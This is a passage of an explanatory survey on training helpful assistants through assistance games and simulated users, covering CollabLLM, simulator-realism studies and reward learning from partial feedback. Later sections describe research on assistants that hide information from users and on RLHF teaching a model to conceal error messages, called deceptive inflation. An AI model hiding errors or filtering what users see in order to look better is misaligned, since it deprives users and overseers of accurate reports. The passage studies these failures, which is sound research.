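The simulated result is somewhat biased towards AssistanceZero, because it was tested with the same simulated human it had trained with. The study with real people doesn't have this bias. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone and with each of three helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone ($p < 0.05$, one-sided). Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke others that were wrong for the same reason.

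Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a full RLHF baseline. They argue that RLHF usually compares single actions, and that nobody can sensibly judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. This is a good reason not to compare single steps, but raters could have compared finished games, as they compared clips and conversations in earlier work. The researchers add that imitation alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. That is weak evidence for this experiment, where the imitation assistant had only nine recorded games with a human helper to learn from and was nearly useless. The experiment therefore shows that solving the assistance game beat imitation with little data, but not how it compares with preference learning.

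### When the human model is wrong

A best response is best only for the human policy the developer assumed. Suppose everyone who asks for last year's sales is equally likely to open the January-to-December table, whichever year they mean. Opening the table is then no evidence of which year they mean, and the probability of the calendar year should stay at 0.6. An assistant with the old figures in its human model would still raise it to 0.92 and guess. It would expect a reward of 0.91 but receive 0.54 on average, whereas asking would have earned 0.85.

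One reply is to assume less about the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal a robot assumed a simulated demonstrator to be. The robot did best at an intermediate setting, because it learns nothing from the demonstration if it assumes random behaviour, and many goals lead to the same demonstration if it assumes perfection.

Developers can also estimate the human policy from data. Fern and colleagues start by assuming that people are close to rational and revise that assumption as they observe the user. AssistanceZero's results with real people suggest that a model of the human based on 18 recorded games can be good enough when the task is building houses. People can behave unexpectedly in many more ways in a conversation, and an assistant that misreads a user may never find out, because some users will not notice its mistakes.

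### Goals that change or are still forming

The game also assumes one human with one fixed goal, although the reward can depend on the state. A user who wants calendar-year figures until the auditors call and financial-year figures afterwards has a single, fixed $\omega$ that includes both wishes. But the game can't represent a manager and a user who want different years unless someone first decides how to combine their wishes. It also provides no way to score an assistant that changes what the user wants.

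A further difficulty is that people often don't know what they want until they have tried it. A user may try three chart styles before choosing one. If the assistant assumes she already knows her preferences, it will treat her trying the first style as evidence that she likes it.

*The assistive multi-armed bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) studies this problem with a human who learns the value of slot machines by playing them. The robot sees the human's choices but not the payoffs, and it decides which machine to play. Methods that assume people act nearly optimally for their own preferences can fail here, because the human's early choices are partly experiments.

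A person who learns better alone doesn't necessarily make a better teammate for the robot. Suppose one player repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. This strategy is crude, but it reveals every payoff to anyone watching. A player who weighs all past results would probably earn more alone, but would often make the same choice after a win as after a loss, so a robot with a good memory could learn more from the crude player. This is another reason not to judge an assistance method by how well the human model plays alone.

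### Hiding information to help

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state. Real assistants often see things that users don't, such as the web pages behind a summary. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares the human's goal would ever hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have had the same effects and the same immediate reward but given the human more information.

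The game does sometimes reward openness. In one example, an assistant installs software on a machine where error messages are switched off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If the messages stay off, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. The best assistant therefore switches the messages on, so that she runs the experiment only when the software works, which is worth 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that RLHF can create an incentive to hide error messages.

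But they also find three situations in which the best assistant hides something:

- **The assistant knows something it can't say.** A user asks for a list of available versions of a software package. Only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software, and it can only remove entries from the list. If six versions are available and two work, a random choice from the full list succeeds a third of the time, and a choice from the shortened list always succeeds.
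- **The assistant needs to learn what the user wants.** A user has to choose between two similar computers, and the assistant makes one of them look like a different type. Her choice then reveals which type she prefers, and the assistant can use this for later jobs.
- **The user makes mistakes.** A full manual shows which of two settings is better and whether the gain is 1 or 7. A short summary shows only which is better, so the expected gain is 4. If the user follows the logistic choice rule, she earns $4\,\sigma(4) \approx 3.93$ with the summary and $\tfrac12\big[\sigma(1) + 7\,\sigma(7)\big] \approx 3.86$ with the manual, because small differences lead to more mistakes.

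Two theorems limit the first result. If the assistant can send the user unlimited messages that take no time and that she understands perfectly, some optimal pair of policies involves no such hiding. The second theorem assumes that the user knows the assistant's policy. A shortened list can then tell her more than the full one, because she knows that every missing version is incompatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair always avoids interference when it is judged by what the assistant's whole policy tells such a user. In practice, reading messages takes time, and few users know what policy their assistant follows.

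In a simulation where a human chose among five products, hiding options became more useful as the assistant gained private information. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid as many products as it could, which amounted to making the choice for her.

Hiding information in this way benefits the human only if the assistant is right about her goal. If it misjudges what she needs, it may remove the one version she wanted, along with the evidence that would have let her correct the assistant. A user can't tell from the hiding alone whether an assistant is helpful or manipulative, so she needs to know when it filters what she sees and be able to switch the filter off, as Emmons and colleagues suggest.

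### Language-model versions

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model through an assistance game, though they have not built it. The human's and the assistant's messages are the actions, and the conversation so far is the state. The hidden $\omega$ is a task description taken from a large collection. One language model simulates a person who wants the task done, and another judges at the end whether the assistant has done it. For coding, $\omega$ could be a set of tests that the simulated human can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs that nobody had noticed.

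Some existing methods already come close to solving assistance games. By the reduction above, training an assistant with a fixed simulated user who has a hidden goal, and rewarding it for meeting that goal, amounts to solving one. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this over two turns in their clarifying-question experiments, with the user's expected answer as $\omega$.

Another line of work avoids inferring goals. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers, Ellis and colleagues, describes a method that rewards an assistant for increasing the influence of the human's actions on the environment, a quantity known as empowerment. They tested it in Overcooked. Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research lists this paper and a language-model successor, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, under *Assistance games, assistive agents*. An empowerment reward needs no list of possible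 goals, but the sales assistant can't work out from it which year to use. Giving the user both sets of figures would keep her options open, but she would have to choose between them and might choose wrongly.

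## Training against simulated users

Most of the language-model experiments described so far replace the user with another model, called a user simulator. The trajectory objective averages over everything that might follow a reply, so training needs many continuations of the same conversation. People can't supply these, because they can't forget a reply they have read and then respond to a different one.

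People are also slow and expensive. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) paid people 10 dollars for each conversation with a writing assistant, and conversations averaged 28.4 minutes. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant on batches of 8,192 samples. If each sample were a conversation like those in the writing study, one batch would take people about 3,900 hours and cost about 82,000 dollars.

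The usual simulator is a general language model instructed to play a user with a particular goal. Developers can restart a conversation with it at any point and continue it as many times as they like. As with the human models in Minecraft, the choice of simulator affects how well the assistant's skills carry over to real people.

### The CollabLLM reward

CollabLLM scores a reply by simulating what comes after it. Wu and colleagues call this score the multiturn-aware reward:

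$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message, $m$ is the assistant's reply, $f$ is what follows, and $g$ is the user's goal, which the simulator knows and the assistant doesn't. This is in effect a Q-value, with the simulator as the human policy. The reward for the whole conversation $t$ has three terms:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \approx \underbrace{S(\text{result}, y_g)}_{\text{task}} - \underbrace{\min[\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1]}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{R_{\text{LLM}}(t)}_{\text{engagement}}$$

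The task term compares the finished document, program or answer with a reference $y_g$, so a wrong result lowers the score even if the simulated user never notices the error. The length term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write. A judge model scores the conversation for engagement on a scale from 0 to 1.

The weight $\lambda$ was 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics. A document conversation of 2,000 tokens therefore loses 0.2 from its reward, and a mathematics conversation of the same length loses 1, the maximum. Every model in the study averaged more than 2,000 tokens per mathematics conversation, so extra length no longer lowered the reward towards the end of a typical one.

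Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so CollabLLM simulates a window of at most $w$ future turns. Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ and averaged three simulated futures for each reply. In the sales report example, a window of 0 would give a clarifying question no credit for the task, because no figures exist yet. With a window of 1, the user can answer and the assistant can fill in the right year.

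One example shows the same effect in programming. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a language-processing library, but doesn't say which of the library's word splitters to use or whether to remove common words. One reply makes assumptions and writes the code, and the other asks about the missing details. A judge of single replies preferred the code. The task score alone was zero for both replies, since the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The multiturn-aware reward was clearly higher for the question, especially with windows of 2 and 3.

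To train the assistant, the researchers first generated conversations offline. At each turn, they sampled several replies from GPT-4o, ranked them by the multiturn-aware reward, and continued from the best one. They used these conversations to train Llama-3.1-8B either to imitate the best replies or to prefer them to the worse ones. They then trained it online, using rewards for its own replies.

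### Results on three tasks

GPT-4o-mini simulated the user, both in training and in the main tests. Each task was to write a document resembling one of 100 published articles, or to solve one of 600 programming problems or 200 hard mathematics problems. For documents, the task score was BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with the original. The table compares the untrained model, the same model prompted to ask questions, and the version of CollabLLM trained online by direct preference optimisation.

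| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: engagement | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: engagement | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Mathematics: correct | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Mathematics: engagement | 44 | 46 | 60 |

Wu and colleagues report average relative gains over the better baseline of 18.5 per cent for task performance and 46.3 per cent for engagement. In absolute terms, the task gains were 1.8 BLEU points, two percentage points and four percentage points.

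The engagement figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a model judge of engagement is used in both the reward and the tests. The test rubric gives top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model trained on such a judge's scores should do well. On documents, engagement rose by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with the untrained model. BLEU rose by 0.046 on the same scale, and the reduction in length would add 0.049 to the reward at the training value of $\lambda$. If these test scores approximate the terms of the reward, engagement accounts for about 83 per cent of the improvement in reward.

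The baselines also had no access to GPT-4o's replies, so some of the task gains may come from imitating a stronger model. The experiment that varied the reward is a better test of the objective. On the document task, the multiturn-aware reward led to higher BLEU, shorter conversations and more engagement than three rewards for the immediate reply.

The CollabLLM model trained on code also asked for clarification more often on a new task, answering questions about short texts. It did so in 53 per cent of ambiguous cases, up from 16 per cent before training, but also in 28 per cent of cases that needed no clarification, up from 10 per cent.

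### The 201-person study

Wu and colleagues then asked 201 online workers to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns, without knowing which it was. With CollabLLM, satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher and people spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the untrained model. They spent 15.6 per cent less time than with the model prompted to ask questions. One participant criticised the prompted model for repeatedly asking the same questions, though another also had to repeat information to CollabLLM.

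Of the people who used CollabLLM, 56.9 per cent gave their document a score of 9 or 10, compared with 39.3 per cent of those who used the untrained model. These ratings avoid the problem with the engagement score, because nobody trained the assistant on them. But participants rated documents they had helped to write, and satisfied writers may overlook faults. Because the study required at least eight turns, it also can't show whether CollabLLM would have let people finish in fewer.

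### Changing only the simulator

CollabLLM differed from its baselines in several ways. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) isolated the simulator's effect. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same algorithm and judge models, and changed only the simulated user.

The simplest simulator was a model instructed to play a user. A second version opened each conversation with a real user's first message, and a third was instructed to adopt different personas, such as an impatient user. The fourth used the same underlying model but was fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. This made it a behaviour clone of the human side of a conversation.

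In the main test, 283 people worked on the same three kinds of writing as in the CollabLLM study. At each turn, for at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side, and the conversation continued from the reply they chose.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
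| Fine-tuned simulator, against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

Training with the simplest simulator therefore made no measurable difference to people. A developer would not have discovered this by testing the assistant on the simulator used to train it. The next table gives win rates on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, and the judges' scores out of 100 for simulated conversations.

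| Assistant trained with | WildBench win rate against untrained | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing model, real first messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-playing model with personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

When a role-playing model played the user, all four trained assistants scored about the same. With the fine-tuned user simulator, their scores were almost 10 points apart. The assistant in the last row had trained with this simulator, which is an advantage, but it also led by 6 points with another fine-tuned simulator that none of the four had trained with. Its lead over the assistant trained with real first messages grew as conversations got longer.

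Using a larger simulator produced significantly better assistants only when the simulator was fine-tuned, not when it was a general model playing the role of a user. With fine-tuned simulators, the assistant's win rate on WildBench rose from 67.9 per cent with a 7-billion-parameter simulator to 75.0 per cent with a 32-billion-parameter one. Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger general model writes more fluently without becoming more like a user. The choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and hardly at all for mathematics and code, where success depends mainly on solving the problem.

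### Why the two user studies disagree

CollabLLM also trained with a role-playing simulator, yet people liked the result. Both studies used the same kinds of writing task, so some other difference in their design probably explains the different outcomes.

CollabLLM's users rated the interaction and the finished document, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants chose between single replies. In a side-by-side choice, people may prefer a complete draft to a clarifying question, even if the question would lead to a better document. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants praised the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts, so it evidently didn't mostly ask questions.

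The rewards also differed. CollabLLM's reward compared the result with a reference text and penalised length, whereas Suh and colleagues relied entirely on the judges' scores. An accurate task score may partly make up for an unrealistic simulated user. CollabLLM also learned from GPT-4o's conversations before its online stage and used an assistant with 8 billion parameters instead of 3 billion. Training one assistant with CollabLLM's reward against both kinds of simulator would help separate these explanations.

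Wang and colleagues had little success replicating CollabLLM's results with another model, Gemma-3-4B. The offline version of CollabLLM raised BLEU from 32.2 to 33.1, a gain smaller than the variation between runs, and accuracy in mathematics stayed at 82.3 per cent. However, Gemma's initial accuracy in mathematics was far higher than CollabLLM's 11 per cent, and the replication left out the online stage.

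### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely simulators resemble people. It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop, normally with a language model as the customer. The study compared 451 people, who played the customer in the test's 165 tasks, with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

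For each feature of behaviour, they compared the simulator's rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \cdot \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent, which gives a similarity score of 48. The researchers combined such features into scores for communication style, information sharing, clarification and reactions to errors. Their overall index averages these four scores with two others. One compares the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and the other compares the ratings that the simulator and people give the agent.

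The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Short messages made up 29 per cent of what people wrote but 1 per cent of what GPT-4o wrote. Simulators tended to give all the details at once, and they calmly tried another approach in situations where people complained.

These differences make the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and a higher share with most simulators, up to 77.8 per cent.

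Simulators were also unreliable as judges. GPT-5.1 overestimated people's ratings of how human-like the agent was by 55 per cent of the rating scale. If it overrated all replies equally, this would not affect training, which depends only on differences in reward. A judge that overrates particular habits, such as cheerful agreement, is more worrying. The benchmark's automatic check was a poor substitute, because people judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded.

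One result seems to contradict Suh and colleagues. Four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2 on the index. One of them was UserLM-8B (62.0), the first model trained with the recipe behind Suh and colleagues' best simulator. The agent also succeeded less often with all four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions rather than to more realistic behaviour. UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

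The two results are compatible if a simulator's value depends on the task. WildChat consists of open-ended requests to a chatbot, so a model fine-tuned on it gets few examples of tasks like returning a parcel under a given order number. The studies also measure different things, and a simulator that sends polite messages at the wrong rate can still be useful for training an assistant. Neither study tested whether the index predicts how much people like an assistant trained with a given simulator.

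The people in this study were playing assigned customers rather than resolving problems of their own, so even the human figures may differ from those in real customer service. Simulated users are also hard to improve through prompting. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to imitate the human habits they had found, some features of its behaviour became more realistic, but its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

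### A simulator that notices every error

The guess-or-ask example shows how one unrealistic habit in a simulated user can change what an assistant learns. Suppose the simulated user knows which year she wants and compares every answer with it. Her checking rate is $q = 1$, so guessing is worth 0.88 and asking 0.85, and the assistant learns to guess. Real users with $q = 0.5$ catch only half of its errors, and its return falls to 0.54, although asking would still have earned 0.85. A test with the same simulator would show guessing as an improvement of 0.03 over asking.

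Many simulators have the information needed to behave like this. CollabLLM gives its simulated writer the target document and instructs it to look for gaps between that document and the assistant's draft. It also tells the simulator that a user with little knowledge may miss incorrect statements, but a model that has the answer may not imitate such a user convincingly.

The simulator doesn't have to match people exactly. At a simulated checking rate of 0.9, guessing is worth 0.812, which is 0.272 too high for users with $q = 0.5$, but the assistant still learns to ask. It learns the wrong action only if the simulated rate is above 0.956. A small minority of careless simulated users would keep the rate below that. If 5 per cent of simulated users notice no errors and the rest notice all of them, the average rate is 0.95, and the assistant learns to ask.

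With these payoffs, training against simulated users who are too careless is also much safer than training against ones who are too careful. An assistant that learns to ask loses 0.03 per request if its real users notice every error, whereas one that learns to guess loses 0.65 per request if they notice none.

Wang and colleagues give a general bound on the difference between simulated and real returns for a fixed policy over $H$ turns:

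$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H - i)\,\delta_i$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per turn, and $\delta_i$ measures how far the simulator's response probabilities at turn $i$ are from people's. If $\delta_i$ is 0.02 at every turn, the bound is 6 per cent of the largest possible return for 5 turns and 21 per cent for 20. This share grows with the number of turns for the same reason that errors compound in behaviour cloning. An unrealistic early message leads to a conversation that people would not have had, and everything after it may be wrong too.

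Training can make the problem worse by choosing the policy that looks best in simulation. If every policy's simulated return is within $B$ of its real return, the chosen policy can be up to $2B$ worse than the best, because simulation may overestimate the chosen policy's return by $B$ and underestimate the best policy's by $B$. In the sales example, only the value of guessing is wrong, by 0.34, and the assistant ends up 0.31 below the best policy.

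### Calibrating the simulator

Wang and colleagues try to reduce $\delta_i$ by fine-tuning the simulator before training the assistant. They use recorded conversations to train the simulator to reproduce the user's next message, given the correct answer, the conversation so far and the assistant's latest reply. They then train the assistant with this simulator, rewarding only the final result. The table gives averages over three runs.

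| Assistant's training | Documents: BLEU | Documents: tokens | Mathematics: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2,470 | 82.3% |
| On fixed conversation histories | 33.8 | 3,090 | 85.0% |
| With a prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4,000 | 89.3% |
| With the fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 2,270 | 91.5% |

Practice with the prompted simulator made the assistant wordier and considerably worse at documents. Fine-tuning the simulator avoided this. In mathematics, most of the gain came from interactive practice. The further gain from calibration was smaller than the variation between runs with the prompted simulator.

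Wang and colleagues describe their method as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but the recorded conversations came from simulations with a larger language model, Qwen3-235B. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can benefit from a better simulator, but not that this simulator resembles people. The researchers also want the simulator to persistently reject incorrect solutions. This stops an assistant from winning approval for confident mistakes, but it pushes the checking rate towards 1, which teaches the assistant to guess in the sales example.

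### Simulators that rate each reply

Suh and colleagues used separate judge models to score simulated conversations. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user provides the score. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply, which includes a short thought and a rating from 1 to 5.

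The researchers trained the simulator on about 130,000 WildChat conversations. WildChat doesn't record what users thought, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer users' assessments from the conversations. They then compared the simulator's ratings with people's ratings of 909 other conversations. With 4 billion parameters, the trained simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with people's, compared with 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. For the largest models, the difference was small (0.38 against 0.34).

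Naous and colleagues then used the average rating over a conversation as the reward for training a small assistant. The share of WildBench requirements it met rose from 28.8 to 41.4 per cent. It reached 41.1 per cent with an external judge and the same simulator, and 39.8 per cent with a judge and a simulator that was only prompted. The ratings worked about as well as a judge and needed less than half the computation. The gap between trained and prompted simulators was much smaller than in Suh and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because every conversation in this one opened with a real user's message. Naous and colleagues did not test the assistants with people.

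Accurate ratings of this kind create a new difficulty because users are often satisfied with wrong answers. The simulated thoughts were deliberately limited to faults a user could notice. If a user who misses a wrong figure is as satisfied as one who receives the right figure, guessing earns 0.94 at $q = 0.5$, as it would with too short a horizon, so the assistant guesses instead of asking, even though the simulator's checking rate is exactly right. A developer can avoid the problem by simulating the user's behaviour realistically and scoring the result against a known goal, as in CollabLLM's task term.

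### Predicting the user's reply

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, also train with a simulated user, but they teach the assistant to imagine the user's reaction before it replies. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it goes through these steps:

1. It writes the draft without showing it to the user.
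2. It predicts how the user would reply.
3. If the predicted reply is dissatisfied, it revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times.
4. It shows the user the last version.

During training, the simulator also replies to the discarded drafts, which gives the assistant a correct answer for every prediction. The assistant learns from these replies and from a reward for the finished task, minus a small penalty for the user's effort.

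The baseline was an assistant trained for the same reward without drafting or prediction. The new method raised accuracy in mathematics from 74.1 to 79.6 per cent. It raised the share of program tests passed from 48.9 to 51.1 per cent, a gain smaller than the standard error of either figure. Another comparison shows the effect of prediction more clearly, because both assistants kept the drafting steps but only one was trained on predictions. That assistant had higher task scores in all three fields, and its users had to send 8 per cent fewer replies for code and 17 per cent fewer for writing.

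Prediction helps when the assistant can foresee a mistake, such as using a format the user has already ruled out. The assistant can't predict which year the user has in mind, and the researchers say it should ask in such cases. After training, however, asking made up 0 per cent of their assistant's actions in mathematics, 2.9 per cent in coding and 32.7 per cent in writing. When they added an incentive to keep using all three actions, the assistant asked more often and scored lower.

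Zeng and colleagues attribute this to how much each task leaves open, since a mathematics problem is fully stated. The simulator may also have contributed, because it has reference information about each task and mathematics conversations stop early only when a correct answer appears. With such a user, a model can easily find out what she wants by showing a draft and waiting for corrections, as it can by guessing when $q = 1$. All the experiments used simulated users, and the researchers call a study with real users the most important next step.

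### Giving the teacher access to the user's mind

A simulator's hidden state can also help produce training examples. In *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user has a written record of goals, beliefs, mood and trust, which changes during the conversation. A second model, called the Oracle, reads this record and writes the assistant's replies. A student model that sees only the conversation then learns to imitate the Oracle.

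Without the record, a teacher model has to guess what the user is thinking, and its mistakes become training data. Student models trained on the Oracle's replies improved on every measure of personalisation in the study, gaining 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points at writing replies that respect a user's stated preferences. On reasoning about other people's beliefs, two of the three models improved on all the tests, and the third got worse on two of them. All of these tests were benchmarks, and the mental states were the simulator's own variables, which nobody had compared with what real users think.

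The method also has the same risk as cloning perfect demonstrators. An Oracle that can read which year the user means never asks about it, so the student has to guess unless earlier messages reveal the year, and guessing earns 0.448 in the sales example.

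## Why the joint reward is hard to learn

In a simulation, the developer sets the user's goal, so a program can check whether the assistant met it. With real users, the developer has to infer the joint reward from ratings, comparisons or behaviour. The people who supply these often don't know how the interaction turned out.

### Errors that raters can't see

If raters count an unnoticed wrong answer as a success, guessing at $q = 0.5$ appears to be worth 0.94, although its true value is 0.54. Guessing then looks better than asking, which is worth 0.85. A horizon that ends too early has the same effect.

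*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In its main example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. If the log shows no errors, the assistant may have left the system untouched, or it may have hidden the error from a failed installation. If raters assume the more favourable explanation, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

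In the formal model, a trajectory $\tau$ with true return $G(\tau)$ produces an observation $o(\tau)$. The rater has a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$ about which trajectory lies behind the observation, and judges by the average return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau')$$

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ in place of $G$. With unlimited comparisons, and observations that involve no chance, it favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$. If $E^+$ is the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy's trajectories and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them, then

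$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

A policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is really worse must therefore have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues define two corresponding failures: deceptive inflation, in which a policy appears to get more reward than it does, and overjustification, in which it gives up true reward to make a good impression. They prove that any suboptimal policy learned in this way shows at least one of these failures.

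Guessing is a case of deceptive inflation. Raters overestimate each unnoticed error by 2, and such errors make up 20 per cent of cases at $q = 0.5$, so the rated return of 0.94 exceeds the true return of 0.54 by 0.4. To illustrate overjustification, suppose raters doubt a correct answer given without workings and score it 0.7. Adding ten pages of workings raises the score to 0.9 but wastes time worth 0.1. The assistant learns to add the workings, and the true return falls from 1 to 0.9.

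Raters have made such mistakes in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Raters don't need to see each error to give accurate feedback on average. When the assistant guesses the calendar year at $q = 0.5$, users leave 80 per cent of the reports uncorrected, and a quarter of those are wrong. A rater who knew this would score an uncorrected report at $0.75 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot (-1) = 0.5$, and the average score for guessing would equal its true value of 0.54. Lang and colleagues show that $J_{\text{obs}}$ equals $J$ for any ideal reasoner who knows the policy and the environment, a case they call unrealistic. But asking scores higher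 than guessing here as long as raters think that more than 5.6 per cent of uncorrected reports are wrong, which is far below the actual 25 per cent.

If the developer knows what raters believe, the true returns can sometimes be recovered from their scores. A score of 0.5 for an uncorrected calendar-year report gives one equation:

$$0.75\,G(\text{right}) + 0.25\,G(\text{wrong}) = 0.5$$

The true values, $G(\text{right}) = 1$ and $G(\text{wrong}) = -1$, satisfy the first equation, but so does setting both to 0.5, which would make an unnoticed error harmless. If the assistant sometimes guesses the financial year, raters who know the odds believe that 4 in 7 uncorrected reports are right, and score each uncorrected report at $1/7$. This adds a second equation, $\tfrac47 G(\text{right}) + \tfrac37 G(\text{wrong}) = \tfrac17$. Only the true values satisfy both equations, as long as right figures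 are worth the same whichever year the user wanted.

Lang and colleagues prove the general result that, when the developer knows the raters' beliefs, feedback determines the returns up to a constant and a set of errors they call the ambiguity. In some cases the ambiguity vanishes, but in others it permits arbitrarily bad policies. The 2025 work on human beliefs describes what raters believe in terms of features, such as whether the figures are right. The ambiguity then disappears if beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Finding out what raters believe is the harder problem.

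A developer can also wait for the consequences. *RLHS* (2025), whose name refers to simulated hindsight, looks at what users decide after the interaction and how well those decisions serve them. If a share $d$ of unnoticed errors comes to light before users give their rating, guessing appears to be worth $0.94 - 0.4d$ at $q = 0.5$. Asking then scores higher once $d$ exceeds 22.5 per cent, so the delay doesn't have to expose every error. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a monitor the full trajectory, which helps when the record contains evidence of the error. It doesn't help with the sales report, because the record doesn't contain the year the user had in mind.

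### Different explanations of the same behaviour

Even when raters see everything, their choices do not fully determine the reward. Lang and colleagues restate a 2023 result by Skalse and colleagues that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the choice probabilities for all pairs of trajectories determine every trajectory's return up to one additive constant. This is because each win rate corresponds to exactly one difference in return. The constant does not affect which policy is best.

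The comparisons do not determine how the return is divided among the turns. In a two-turn conversation with a return of 1, each turn may have contributed 0.5, or the first may have contributed 0 and the second 1. A developer who only uses the total for each conversation does not need to know the division, but assigning credit to individual turns requires it.

The result also requires the developer to know how people turn their values into choices. When the data are behaviour instead of ratings, this is usually unknown. Let $c$ be the share of users who want calendar-year figures. If the assistant always guesses the calendar year, users leave a share $1 - (1-c)q$ of the reports uncorrected. Two very different populations give the same number:

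$$c = 0.6,\; q = 0.5: \quad 1 - 0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.8$$
$$c = 0.8,\; q = 1: \quad 1 - 0.2 \cdot 1 = 0.8$$

Guessing is worth 0.54 in the first population and 0.94 in the second, so the assistant should ask in the first and guess in the second. The developer can't find out which population they have by logging more guesses. A developer who treats every uncorrected report as correct is in effect assuming the second.

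Lang and colleagues cite a more general result from 2018, in which Armstrong and Mindermann show that nobody can learn a person's policy and values together without further assumptions. Any behaviour that maximises a reward $r$ could come from a person who wants to maximise $r$, a person whose reward is $-r$ but who consistently minimises it, or a person who wants nothing and acts from habit. All three explanations fit all possible data equally well, but the first two give the assistant opposite goals and the third gives it none. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because a minus sign adds almost nothing to the description and wanting nothing is even simpler to describe.

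Developers therefore need an assumption they have good reason to believe. In the sales example, they can reasonably assume that people answer a direct question about the year truthfully. If the assistant asks in a small random share of conversations, developers learn from the answers that $c$ is 0.6, and the correction rate of 20 per cent then gives $q = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5$. A hundred answers are enough to distinguish 60 per cent from 75.5 per cent, the share above which guessing would be better at this correction rate. Some parts of the latent state are harder to ask about, because people may not know how much they trust an assistant or how much skill they have lost.

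### One score for many turns

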